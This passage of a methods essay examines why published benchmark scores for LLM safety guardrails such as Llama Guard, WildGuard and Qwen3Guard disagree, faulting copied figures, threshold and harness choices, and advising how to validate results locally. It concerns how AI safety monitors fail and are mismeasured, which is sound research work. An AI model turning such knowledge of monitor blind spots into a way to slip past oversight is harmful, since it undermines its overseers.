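| Llama Guard 3 8B | ToxicChat | 53.8 | 54.0 | 29.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | ToxicChat | 70.8 | 70.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | ToxicChat | 65.1 | 64.4 | 54.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | OpenAI moderation prompts | 79.5 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| WildGuard 7B | OpenAI moderation prompts | 72.1 | 72.6 | 72.7 |
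| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | OpenAI moderation prompts | 66.5 | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | BeaverTails responses | 67.9 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| WildGuard 7B | BeaverTails responses | 84.4 | 84.1 | 84.1 |

On OpenAI's prompts and BeaverTails, the three teams' scores agree to within about half a point. On ToxicChat, the first two teams still agree, but the third team, Oblakov and colleagues, reports scores 10 to 27 points lower for every guardrail in the table. A bad prompt template or a broken parser would lower one guardrail's scores on most datasets. Here every guardrail's score drops on one dataset, so the cause is probably the ToxicChat items or labels that the third team used.

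Lek and colleagues measured 30.2% for ShieldGemma 27B on ToxicChat, where the Qwen Team reports 72.9%, and 50.9% on OpenAI's prompts, where the Qwen Team reports 80.5%. Most other guardrails' scores on these two datasets differ by no more than a few points between the two reports, so the two teams probably ran ShieldGemma 27B differently.

Oblakov and colleagues report that HiveTraceGuard-Pro has a recall of 42% on ToxicChat, an F1 of 50.6%, and a harmonic mean of recall and specificity of 58.8%. These three figures are consistent only if between 6% and 10% of the items count as harmful. That range includes the 7.2% in NVIDIA's table of ToxicChat results, so the share of harmful items looks normal.

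For Qwen3Guard 8B, the same harmonic mean is 69.9%. Combined with an F1 of 58% and about 7% of items being harmful, this implies a recall of about 55% and an FPR of about 3%. Its recall was much higher in the Qwen Team's test. Recall can't be lower than F1/(2 − F1), so the F1 of 82.8% in loose mode means a recall of at least 71%. Strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so its recall was also at least 71%.

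About the usual number of items count as harmful, then, but the guardrails miss far more of them. Either the harmful labels are on different items, or the guardrails were given different text than the labels describe. ToxicChat contains both the users' prompts and the chatbot's replies. If the labels described the prompts but the guardrails were given the replies, many harmful prompts that the chatbot refused would look like misses. This is only a guess, because Oblakov and colleagues don't state which label column they used or whether they tested the guardrails on prompts or replies.

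| Possible cause of the ToxicChat gap | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Strict or loose mode | Confirmed as part of the gap for Qwen3Guard 8B: 14 of the 25 points between 82.8% and 58% |
| Threshold | Very unlikely: Lek and colleagues used a fixed 0.5 and still got 54.0% for Llama Guard 3 |
| Prompt template or output parsing | Unlikely: the same guardrails agree across reports on other datasets |
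| Contamination | Cannot explain it unless the teams scored different items |
| Dataset release or split | Open |
| Label column, or prompts confused with replies | Open |

### Dataset release and selection

A dataset's creators can correct labels or remove rows without changing its name. ToxicChat has at least two releases, toxicchat1123 and toxicchat0124. Oblakov and colleagues checked the later release for overlap with their training data and scored the guardrails on a split of 5,083 rows, apparently from that release. The Qwen Team doesn't specify a release or split in its list of test sets.

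None of these reports gives a guardrail's scores on both releases, but we can calculate how many labels a revision would have to change to lower WildGuard's F1 from 70.8% to 43.5%. Suppose both teams scored the same 5,083 prompts, 366 of them (7.2%) were labelled harmful in the Qwen Team's version, and WildGuard gave the same verdicts each time. The revision would then have to change at least 99 labels, and 99 would be enough only if every change relabelled a correctly flagged prompt as safe. Anyone who loads both releases can count the changed labels, and if there are fewer than 99, the revision alone doesn't explain the lower score.

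SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses labelled for harm, shows another gap across all guardrails. This time Lek and colleagues are the outlier.

| Guardrail | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Hoover and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard | 64.2 | 63.6 | 92.4 |
| NemoGuard | 57.6 | 53.9 | 92.4 |

The teams probably selected different rows or used different rules for what counts as harmful. This matters for Wang and Li's ranking. Their own guardrail, OpenGuardrails, scores 95.4% on SafeRLHF, 25 points above the best score they copied, but they may have tested it on a version closer to the one that Lek and colleagues used. OpenGuardrails leads the average over the four English response datasets by 8.0 points, but by only 2.1 points without SafeRLHF.

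### Label mapping and strict or loose mode

Datasets define unsafe content differently, so a guardrail can apply its own policy consistently and still score badly on a dataset that follows another. WildGuard's F1 is 89.4% on the original Aegis prompts but 72.1% on OpenAI's, where its precision is lower because it flags too much. The Qwen Team finds more of this inconsistency in prompt datasets than in response datasets. It suggests that some annotators label a borderline prompt safe because the main model may still answer it safely, while others label it unsafe to stop the risk at the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the team doesn't test it.

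Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is meant for such items. The Qwen Team trained models on different mixes of safe and unsafe examples and marked an item as controversial when a stricter and a more lenient model disagreed about it. Counting these items as unsafe rather than safe can raise or lower F1 by more than 10 points.

| Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 on prompts | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
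| OpenAI moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Average of all seven English prompt datasets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Qwen3Guard 8B a headline average of 90.0%, which is higher than the model averages in either of its two modes. The Qwen Team used the better mode's score for each dataset, as they note under the table. But a user has to choose a mode before seeing the labels, and the competing guardrails have only one score per dataset. One competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averages 87.0%, which is three points below Qwen3Guard 8B's headline average but slightly above its average in either mode alone.

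Oblakov and colleagues don't say how they mapped controversial items, but their scores indicate that they used the strict mapping. They measured 66.1% for the smallest Qwen3Guard on OpenAI's prompts, where the Qwen Team reports 66.5% for strict mode and 77.6% for loose mode. Their 58% on ToxicChat should therefore be compared with the strict score of 68.9%, which leaves 11 points unexplained.

### Threshold policy

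Some testers fix the threshold at 0.5, while others report the best F1 that any threshold achieves on the test items. The second method always gives an F1 at least as high as the first. Lek and colleagues use 0.5 throughout. They argue that developers need to know the share of harmful items in real traffic to tune a threshold well, but often don't.

That is a fair reason not to tune on the test set, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every guardrail. One may score most borderline items above 0.5, and another may score them below it. Lek and colleagues' own results show this effect. Their guardrail, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well a "safe" and an "unsafe" label each help a language model reconstruct hidden words in the text.

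| Guardrail | ToxicChat AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 at 0.5 | Average AUPRC, six datasets | Average F1 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 90.51 | 68.95 | 94.04 | 82.46 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 89.79 | 68.87 | 94.06 | 82.75 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.52 | 77.55 | 92.66 | 84.91 |

Qwen3Guard 4B is better than any other guardrail in the comparison at ranking unsafe ToxicChat prompts above safe ones. Its F1 is still almost 9 points below LLaDA-Guard's, probably because many safe prompts also score above 0.5. In the Qwen Team's tests, the same model's F1 on ToxicChat rises from 69.5% to 82.8% when controversial prompts count as safe.

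At 82.8%, Qwen3Guard 4B would be ahead of LLaDA-Guard, but that comparison would not be fair either unless LLaDA-Guard were also scored at its best threshold. Their ranking on ToxicChat depends on how the thresholds are chosen.

A threshold of 0.5 can also be too high. ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 90.9% on SafeRLHF but an F1 of 26.2%, most likely because few harmful responses reach a score of 0.5.

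Tuning the threshold doesn't always change the score much. When Oblakov and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each of three datasets, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items) rose by at most 0.3 points. On one subset of responses, however, a different threshold raised it by 6.1 points.

### Prompt template

Most recent guardrails are language models, so their verdicts depend on the prompt template placed around the text. The template lists the harm categories, marks who said what, and specifies which message to judge. Two teams can use the same weights and test items but get different scores because their templates differ.

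A guardrail's score can depend on how the test presents the reply to it. In their main tests of responses, Oblakov and colleagues sent each reply to HiveTraceGuard-Pro as if a user had written it, without the original request. In normal use, the guardrail receives the request and then the reply, marked as the assistant's. Switching to the normal form on Aegis 2.0 lowered macro-F1 from 80.7% to 79.9%. The effect is small, but they checked it on only one dataset. It could be larger for a guardrail that lets the user's prompt influence its verdict on the response. When Lek and colleagues tested for this influence, WildGuard changed its decision in about 30% of cases and LLaDA-Guard in 6%.

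Hoover and colleagues measured an F1 of 64.5% for NemoGuard on the WildGuard test set, while the Qwen Team reports 77.5%. Hoover and colleagues' scores for NemoGuard are also 12 points lower on HarmBench and 7 points lower on Aegis 2.0. These differences probably come from how one of the teams ran NemoGuard. The two teams probably used the same items and labels, because their scores for another guardrail, also called WildGuard, differ by at most 1.5 points on each of the six response datasets they share.

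Hoover and colleagues took NemoGuard's instructions from its model card, but the version they print has an extra category for violations of a custom policy. If they also used that version on the safety datasets, the extra category may have changed some verdicts. Random variation between runs may also explain part of the gap.

NemoGuard gives separate verdicts on the user's message and the response, so missing response verdicts could also explain the lower F1, but only if there were many of them. If NemoGuard's precision and recall were both 77.5%, and the scoring code treated every missing verdict as "safe", about 29% of the guardrail's flags would have to be lost to bring F1 down to 64.5%.

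### Output parsing and the harness

The harness turns the guardrail's output into a verdict and determines how items without a verdict are handled. Oblakov and colleagues leave such items out, which removed 421 of 1,709 rows (24.6%) in the worst case in their test. As with GuardReasoner, counting the missing verdicts as passes could give a much lower recall for the same outputs.

Even two harnesses from the same team can give the same guardrail different scores. Oblakov and colleagues used one harness to compare guardrails and another for internal tests. They ran HiveTraceGuard-Pro through both on the same 945 responses, of which 61 (6.5%) were harmful.

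| | Comparison harness | Internal harness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged | 51 of 61 | 50 of 61 |
| Safe responses flagged | 23 of 884 | 38 of 884 |
| Recall | 83.6% | 82.0% |
| FPR | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| Precision | 51/74 = 68.9% | 50/88 = 56.8% |
| F1 | 75.6% | 67.1% |

The totals differ by one correct flag and 15 false alarms, but precision falls by 12 points and F1 by more than 8. Harmful responses are so rare here that there are only about 50 correct flags, so 15 more false alarms lower precision sharply. If harmful and safe responses were equally common, the same recall and FPR would give precisions of 97% and 95%.

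The weights are identical, so the difference must come from how the two harnesses run the model. Oblakov and colleagues note that the same rows can get different labels under their two ways of serving the model, but they don't trace the cause. The totals may also understate the disagreement, because verdicts that changed in opposite directions cancel out.

Such cancellation appears in their larger test of 6,355 requests disguised with misspellings, swapped keyboard layouts and similar changes. The internal harness had 25 more false alarms than the comparison harness but 15 fewer misses, and F1 was 85.3% in one and 85.2% in the other. Similar F1 scores are therefore weak evidence that two harnesses give the same verdicts.

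Two reports can also correctly give different figures for "F1", because the term can mean the score for one class or the average across classes (macro-F1). On the 945 responses, the internal harness gives an F1 of 67.1% for the unsafe class but a macro-F1 of 82.1%. The safe class is large and easy to classify, with an F1 of about 97%, which raises the average.

### Contamination

A guardrail trained on some of the test items may have learned their labels, so its score on them is weaker evidence of how well it handles new items. The published weights are the same in every report, so this contamination can make two reports' scores differ only when they test on different items. For example, one team might use a dataset's test split while another uses the whole dataset, including examples from the guardrail's training data.

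When a guardrail's training data includes test prompts, the size of the effect on its score is hard to guess. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 Aegis 2.0 prompts that also appeared in their training data, their guardrail's F1 changed only from 82.29% to 82.30%.

A guardrail can also score higher on a dataset because it learned the annotators' conventions from the training split, even if it never saw the test items. Hoover and colleagues trained one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on data from four safety datasets, including WildGuard's, and another on an equal amount of their own custom-policy data. The first version had an F1 of 79.6% on the WildGuard test set and 33.3% on DynaBench, while the second had 68.0% and 75.4%. A search for duplicate items would not detect this advantage, so a report should also list, for each guardrail, which of the test datasets supplied training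 data.

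## How should figures taken from other papers be presented?

An external reference figure is a score taken from someone else's paper, model card or documentation. Authors should cite its source and put it in a separate part of the table from the scores they measured themselves. They should not rank, average or subtract scores across the two parts. In some guardrail reports, readers can't tell which scores were measured and which were taken from elsewhere.

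### Fifty-four matching scores

In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compare their own small guardrail with six larger ones. All 54 F1 scores for the larger guardrails in their main table match the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* to the last decimal place. They almost certainly copied these scores, since even Lek and colleagues' closest results usually differed from the Qwen Team's by a few tenths of a point.

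Zaratiana and colleagues cite the Qwen Team's report but don't say that the scores come from it. They write that the competitors follow the evaluation protocol "used by prior work", which explains how guardrails are scored but not who ran the evaluation. They also don't mention that the Qwen3Guard scores are for strict mode.

Some of the scores may be older still, because the Qwen Team doesn't say who tested the competing models either. Its table on detecting refusals gives F1 scores for WildGuard but only dashes for precision and recall, as one would expect if the team had taken the row from a paper that reported only F1.

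The copied scores also have the wrong label. Zaratiana and colleagues describe all their results as macro-F1, but that can't be true of the copied scores on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 harmful prompts. The set has no safe prompts, so if a guardrail misses even one prompt, its F1 for the safe class is zero, and the average of the two classes' F1 scores then can't exceed 50%. WildGuard's score is 99.5%, which is the F1 for the unsafe class when a guardrail flags 99 of the 100 prompts (198/199).

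GLiGuard's score on this set is 97.7%, which fits neither definition. Flagging 95 prompts would give an unsafe-class F1 of 97.4%, and flagging 96 would give 98.0%. Zaratiana and colleagues may have used a different formula, different items or an average over several runs, so GLiGuard's score and the copied ones probably don't measure quite the same thing.

### Why unlabelled copying misleads

Readers will assume that the authors ran every guardrail in a results table, using the data and settings described in the methods section. If the authors copied a score from another paper, the table misleads readers even when the score is correct, because the authors didn't run that test and the methods section doesn't describe it.

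Copying also makes one measurement look like several. The Qwen Team, Wang and Li, Zaratiana and colleagues, and Hoover and colleagues all report an F1 of about 64% for WildGuard on SafeRLHF, the set of chatbot responses discussed above. Lek and colleagues report about 92%, as do Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) in *RSafe*. Wang and Li's score and Zaratiana and colleagues' score are both copies of the Qwen Team's 64.2%, so a reader who counts reports would favour 64% by four to two, although only two measurements support it.

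It is unclear whether there are one or two separate measurements near 92%, because Zheng and colleagues don't say where all their competitors' scores come from. They print the instructions they gave GPT-4o for judging prompts, so they evidently ran that model. They give no source or settings for the four open guardrails in their table. They probably ran these too, since they report accuracy as well as F1 and list the size of each test set, but a sentence saying so would have removed the doubt.

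Copying a figure also spreads any error in it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* scores the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode on the WildGuard test prompts at 85.6% in its main table and 88.4% in a later table on the effect of a training step. The model's other six scores are the same in both tables, so one of the two figures is probably a mistake. Anyone who copies from the main table may be repeating an error, and if the Qwen Team later corrected it, the copies would still show the old figure. Copying can also add new errors, as when Wang and Li listed scores for responses as scores for prompts.

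Authors who copy a score from another paper can't examine the errors behind it, because they don't have the verdicts on individual items. Zaratiana and colleagues read through a sample of GLiGuard's errors and found many questionable reference labels. For example, one prompt labelled "safe" asks for help finding a hit man. They conclude that GLiGuard's true false-positive rate is lower than the benchmarks suggest. That may be so, but the competing guardrails may also have flagged these prompts. If they did, their rates would need the same correction, and the copied F1 scores don't show whether they did.

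### Why attribution is not enough

A footnote crediting the Qwen Team would have shown who measured which scores in Zaratiana and colleagues' table, but the ranking would still have been unsound. On responses, GLiGuard ranks second to Qwen3Guard, with an average F1 of 82.7% against WildGuard's 82.4%. The average covers four datasets, including SafeRLHF, where GLiGuard scores 84.5% and WildGuard's copied score is 64.2%.

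| Average F1 on responses | GLiGuard | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four datasets | 82.7 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Without SafeRLHF | 82.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |

GLiGuard's lead over WildGuard therefore depends on SafeRLHF, the one dataset where WildGuard's published scores differ by 28 points. If GLiGuard's test used the version on which WildGuard scores about 92%, GLiGuard would be behind there too. A footnote would warn careful readers, but the table's ranking and bold type would still lead readers to compare the scores.

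Figures taken from other papers are less likely to mislead when authors keep them apart from their own results. In an appendix, Zheng and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 93.9% on Meta's internal English tests. Their main table gives 47.5% for the same guardrail on ToxicChat. They make clear that the higher score comes from an internal test and don't put it in the same column as the lower one, so readers can see what Meta reports without mistaking it for Zheng and colleagues' own result.

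### How common is copying?

The closest count of how often reports borrow scores covers general language models, not guardrails. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on models with public weights. Of these, 22 took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, and 8 reran the comparison models under one setup.

Türkoğlu started from the 171 language-model designs in Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used software library, on 13 November 2026. The library's documentation linked 82 different papers for 91 of these designs. The other 80 had no linked paper, so the audit does not cover the least documented models. Of the 82 papers, Türkoğlu kept the 64 that named the model, dated from 2020 or later and covered more than a single component, then drew 40 at random, stratified by year.

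Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, coded each report separately. They had to support every answer with a word-for-word quotation, and a script checked that the quotation was in the report. A third model, Grok 4.7, settled disagreements. In 82% of reports, the two coders agreed on whether the report copied scores (Cohen's kappa 0.73), and in 85% they agreed on whether it reran its competitors (kappa 0.77). Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

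The third model therefore decided about seven of the 40 verdicts on copying. Kappa can't detect mistakes that both coders made, and no human had checked the coding when Türkoğlu published it. So the exact count of 22 is uncertain, but a few changed verdicts would not alter the finding that copying is common.

The true number may well be higher. The coders had to support each answer with a quotation, so they could identify copying only where a report gave some sign of it. Türkoğlu's table marks 11 of the 40 reports "NR" for copied scores, which presumably means "not reported". A report that copied scores without saying so, as Zaratiana and colleagues did, would probably be in this group.

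These proportions may not hold for guardrails. Rerunning a large general model can take many processors, while most open guardrails fit on one, so guardrail developers have less reason to copy figures from other papers, though it is unknown whether they copy less often.

An audit from another field shows how rarely published figures are comparable when nobody planned the comparison. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems that use cryptography to run AI models on private data. The figures are mostly running times and amounts of data sent, not recall or FPR. Only 395 of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems share a workload.

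Das and colleagues then checked whether the two systems in each pair also matched in other respects, such as what they kept private, what kind of attacker they assumed and which costs they counted. Only one of the 395 pairs with a shared workload passed every check, and it involved a deliberate reimplementation on the same benchmark. The standard is strict, since a single mismatch rules out a pair and some mismatches may matter little. Even so, the result suggests that a matching dataset name is weak evidence that two guardrail scores are comparable.

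### A registry that keeps sources apart

Software can enforce the separation between measured and external figures. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail project keeps a registry of benchmark scores for the guardrails it supports. Its documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* gives this example of an entry.

| Field | Example | What the field records |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | deepset | The guardrail that produced the score |
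| Category | Prompt injection | The kind of risk under test |
| Value | 0.91 | The score |
| Source | Published, with the model card's address | Whether someone else published the score or the project measured it |
| Dataset | deepset-prompt-injections | The test data |
| Dataset revision | test | The release or split |
| Label mapping | Injection is positive | Which label counts as unsafe |
| Metric | F1 | The formula behind the score |
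| Threshold policy | F1 at 0.5 | How the testers set the threshold |
| Harness | Published: model card | The code that produced the score |
| Contamination | True | Whether the guardrail trained on this dataset |

Mozilla.ai calls the six fields from dataset to harness a comparison cohort. The software treats two scores as comparable only if all six fields match. A score on ToxicChat's 1123 release therefore can't share a ranked column with one on the 0124 release. The same goes for an F1 at a threshold of 0.5 and an F1 at the best threshold.

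Each measured score has a tag with the harness version, and each published score has a tag with the address of its source. A missing score appears as a dash, not a zero, because readers would take a zero for complete failure and it would lower any average. The contamination flag warns readers about a score without hiding it. In the example, deepset's developers had trained the guardrail on the dataset on which it scored 0.91.

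Missing details in the registry's entries can make its comparisons unreliable. Mozilla.ai's page on Llama Guard lists six measured scores, all with the dataset revision "unspecified". One is an F1 of 76.5% on "aegis". The Qwen Team reports scores for Llama Guard 3 8B of 71.5% on the original Aegis prompts and 76.4% on Aegis 2.0, so Mozilla.ai may have used the later set, but we can't tell from the entry. If the software compares the revision fields literally, it will also treat two "unspecified" revisions as the same. It should never match an unspecified revision to anything, including another unspecified one.

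The harness field has a similar weakness. If two developers' model cards both get the label "published: model card", their scores could fall into the same cohort even though the developers used different code. Adding the source's address to the cohort would prevent this. The example entry also has no field for the raw counts or the date of the run, both of which readers need.

### A table with two blocks

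The table below combines three of Mozilla.ai's measurements of Llama Guard 3 with Meta's figures as Zheng and colleagues report them. It is written as Mozilla.ai might publish it, so "here" means Mozilla.ai's own tests.

| Guardrail | Dataset | Result | Threshold | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured here** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3, size not stated | XSTest, revision not stated | FPR 2.8% | The guardrail's own verdict | Mozilla.ai, harness guardrail-bench+ag0.7.4, date not stated |
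| Llama Guard 3, size not stated | OR-Bench, revision not stated | FPR 12.6% | The guardrail's own verdict | As above |
| Llama Guard 3, size not stated | OpenAI moderation prompts, revision not stated | F1 84.1% | The guardrail's own verdict | As above |
| **External, not run here** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta's internal English tests | F1 93.9% | Not stated | Meta, as reported by Zheng and colleagues (2025) |
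| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta's internal English tests | FPR 4.0% | Not stated | As above |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Meta's internal English tests | AUPRC 0.985 | Covers all thresholds | As above |

The source column names both Meta and Zheng and colleagues because the figures are second-hand. Anyone who publishes a table like this should check the figures against Meta's model card and cite it directly. The entries marked "not stated" should stay in the table because they show readers what to find out before relying on a score.

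The figures are divided into blocks because each test used different safe items, so results from different tests can't be compared directly. Without the blocks, a reader might wrongly conclude that Llama Guard 3 does better than Meta reports, because 2.8% is lower than 4.0%, or that it does three times worse, based on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The tests may also have measured different models, since Mozilla.ai's page covers both the 1-billion and the 8-billion-parameter versions, and Mozilla.ai doesn't specify which one it tested.

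Overlapping confidence intervals don't make the comparison valid either. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so an FPR of 2.8% means 7 false positives if the test used all of them. The 95% interval runs from 1.4% to 5.7%, which includes Meta's 4.0%. But the interval estimates Llama Guard's FPR only on prompts like those in XSTest, not on Meta's internal tests.

Authors can rank guardrails within the measured block if every guardrail judged the same items under the same protocol. They should not rank or bold figures in the external block, because those figures often come from different tests. They should never calculate an average or difference using figures from both blocks.

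The text around the table has to follow the same rules. Zaratiana and colleagues write that GLiGuard achieves "the second-highest average F1 of 82.7" on responses. A correct version would be: "GLiGuard's average F1 on four response datasets was 82.7%. We did not run the other guardrails, so we list the Qwen Team's 2025 scores for them separately and do not rank GLiGuard against them."

### Objections to rerunning competitors

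Some systems can't be rerun, either because the provider has withdrawn the version that an earlier paper tested or because the test set is internal to a company. Türkoğlu accepts that copying is sometimes the only option and asks authors to mark the copied scores. This justifies having an external block, but not merging it with the measured one. Many closed models don't need this exception, because testers can run them through the provider's paid interface. *UniGuard* (2026), for example, includes GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among its competitors.

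Reruns also cost money, but for most open guardrails the computing cost is small. Zaratiana and colleagues tested the speed of Qwen3Guard 8B on one A100, a common data-centre processor. It handled 2.5 texts a second when given one at a time and 19 a second in batches of 16. The six main test sets that Zheng and colleagues used contain 29,970 items. At those speeds, Qwen3Guard would take between 26 minutes and 3.3 hours to process them all, although texts longer than the 256 tokens in the speed test would take more time.

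Staff time is the larger cost, since someone has to set up each guardrail and check that its outputs make sense. Zaratiana and colleagues had already done much of this work for two of their six competitors, Qwen3Guard 8B and ShieldGemma 27B, for their speed tests, but they still used copied accuracy scores for both. When the budget doesn't cover running every competitor, a ranking of three guardrails tested locally is more useful than a ranking of ten that mixes local and copied scores.

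Testers can use a developer's settings and still measure the scores themselves. The settings matter because developers know how to configure their own guardrails, which is the best argument for borrowing their figures. An outsider may use the wrong template and get a score that is too low, and the earlier comparisons suggest this has happened. *UniGuard* uses the exact decoding settings that each guardrail's developers recommend. *PGuard* (2026) uses official weights and default settings where they exist, and names two competitors that needed calibration because they had no official settings available.

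This argument also wouldn't justify Zaratiana and colleagues' table. The Qwen Team developed only one of the six guardrails whose scores were copied into it. The other five scores in each column come from a competitor's report rather than from the guardrail's own developer, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

### What external figures are good for

External figures are useful context because they show what a developer claims and can help a buyer decide which guardrails to test. Readers can sometimes use them to calculate limits on other results. For example, if Meta's F1 of 93.9% and FPR of 4.0% come from the same items and threshold, recall must be at least 88.5%, and at least 24% of the items must be unsafe. Most services receive a far smaller share of harmful content than that, so a buyer should expect lower precision in use.

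Figures from other papers can also help testers plan the size of a test. To measure FPR to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 1.96² × F(1 − F) / 0.01² safe items, where F is the expected FPR. Meta's 4.0% gives about 1,500 items, while Mozilla.ai's 12.6% on OR-Bench gives about 4,200. A cautious tester would plan for the larger number. If the borrowed figure is wrong, the confidence interval will be wider or narrower than planned, but the measured rate will not be biased.

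Published figures are perhaps most valuable for checking a test harness. Before testing anything new, testers can run a known guardrail on a public dataset and compare the result with published scores for the same version and settings. Mozilla.ai's F1 of 84.1% for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation prompts would be worth investigating in this way. It is about five points higher than the 79.2% that Zheng and colleagues report for the 8B model, which is in line with the three scores compared earlier. Mozilla.ai may have tested the smaller model or used only some of the prompts, or its harness may have a fault.

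A mismatch between the measured and published scores is a reason to look for the cause rather than adjust the harness until they match, since the published score could be wrong. When the scores agree, the report should still give the one the testers measured, with the published one beside it as an external figure.

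## What makes a result locally validated?

A result is locally validated if the people reporting it measured it themselves, state the data and settings they used, and keep records that let someone else recompute it. They can measure it on a public benchmark, on a sample of their own traffic or in a test of the whole deployed system, but each supports a different claim.

| Test | What its authors can claim | What they still don't know |
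|---|---|---|
| Rerun of a public benchmark | This version, with these settings, has this recall and FPR on these items | The rates on their own traffic |
| Random sample of their own traffic | The guardrail's recall, FPR and precision on this service's messages in this period | Whether the live system returns the same verdicts and acts on them |
| Test of the deployed system | How often harmful content gets through and how often legitimate requests fail | Whether the rates will last when the traffic or a model changes |

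### Benchmark items, own traffic and the live system

Benchmark items and examples written by testers are seldom typical of a service's traffic. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports a precision of 73.3% and a recall of 68.8% for a guardrail on a small adversarial set that the researchers wrote and labelled. They caution that these aren't rates for production traffic, which they would have to sample separately. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a proposal for testing defences against AI-assisted fraud, recommends calculating precision from the false alarms expected on the deployment's own legitimate traffic, and stating the share of traffic assumed to be attacks.

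Similarly, an FPR measured on simulated traffic applies only to requests like the simulated ones. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that blocks web application requests that the user lacks permission to make. It blocked none of 1,732 generated legitimate requests, which puts the upper 95% bound on its FPR at 0.22%. But when the researchers used the applications through a real browser, they found endpoints (addresses that the application responds to) missing from their synthetic data. The guard raised no false alarms there either, but the 0.22% bound does not cover requests to those endpoints.

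A sample of real traffic supports a claim about that traffic only if the testers drew it at random. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) tests a deployed guardrail on new threats, using items from production traffic. The team added benign cases where production supplied too few. This makes the test more informative about false alarms, but it also changes the mix of cases, so the F1 no longer describes the service's traffic.

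*RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from people's long-running conversations with chatbots, handles the same problem well. It includes a sample of 1,227 messages drawn without regard to whether answering them requires memory of earlier conversations, and another sample enriched with messages that require such memory. The researchers use only the unselected sample to calculate every rate that describes the traffic. They report the enriched sample separately because it has enough relevant cases for a useful confidence interval. Guardrail testers can do the same with harmful messages, which are also rare.

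Testing the deployed system can reveal faults that an offline test misses. Lakera, which sells the guardrail Lakera Guard, tells customers that the most common cause of false positives is an application that sends its own system instructions as if the user had written them. A tester who sends only clean user messages to the guardrail would never see these false alarms. Lakera's guide therefore has customers test with attack data first, then with their own benign data, and then in the live application. Lakera also says that a successful evaluation typically finds an FPR of about 0.1% on production data, but gives no data for this figure. To support it at 95% confidence, a customer would need about 3,800 safe messages with no flags.

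Most of the numbers from live monitoring aren't error rates. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that logs how often it blocks messages and how often a shadow policy, which runs without affecting users, disagrees with the active one. The researchers use these figures to find cases worth investigating, not to estimate false positives or false negatives, because a verdict can match the active policy's and still be wrong. Estimating error rates requires items with known labels or a sample that people have judged independently.

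### From written policy to final test

Before anyone labels an item, the testers need to write down what counts as unsafe. This written policy has to settle awkward cases. For example, OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* notes that a model's refusal can itself trigger a flag. Whether that flag is a false positive depends on whether the policy defines unsafe responses by their topic or by the help they give.

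The text alone doesn't always show whether a reply is allowed. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the request, the retrieved contact details and the proposed reply were identical, but a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and prohibited it in the other. Any fixed verdict based only on the text is right for exactly one case in each pair, while a check that consults the policy gets all 128 cases right. Xiao designed the pairs this way, so they don't measure how common such cases are, but they show why reviewers need to see the policy and context that determine what is allowed.

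Next, the testers draw a random sample from all messages in a stated period, including those the guardrail blocked. If they sample some groups more heavily than others, they need to record each group's size so that they can weight the results. Messages from one user or one attack campaign tend to resemble each other, so the testers should treat them as a cluster when calculating the confidence interval.

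At least two people should label each item in the sample, or in a random part of it, without seeing the guardrail's output or each other's labels. Reviewers who know that a message passed the guardrail may be more likely to label it safe. The report should state how closely the reviewers' labels agreed before any discussion, and who settled the disagreements.

High agreement between human annotators doesn't validate a language model's labels. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) asked two annotators to decide whether each of 300 chatbot responses complied with a harmful request, refused it or deflected it. The annotators agreed almost perfectly with each other (kappa 0.95), but much less with the language model that labelled the full dataset (0.60 and 0.63). In most of the disagreements with the model, the annotators labelled a response as compliant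 and the model labelled it as a deflection. Karne could therefore conclude that the automatic labels undercount compliance.

The testers choose the threshold on one set of labelled items and measure the final rates on another. In the third phase of Lakera's guide, customers measure true- and false-positive rates on representative data and then fine-tune the policy settings based on the results, but the guide has no step for measuring the final rates on fresh data.

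The final test should happen once, after all choices are fixed. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, set out a strict version of this rule for Tantular Cyber, their tool for finding security flaws in code. Their protocol blocks any development run that uses the held-out items, and an evaluator who doesn't develop the system controls those items. They would rather accept wide intervals than reuse development items. The protocol is an example of good design, but they haven't run it yet, so it isn't evidence that the design works.

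### A threshold that did not transfer

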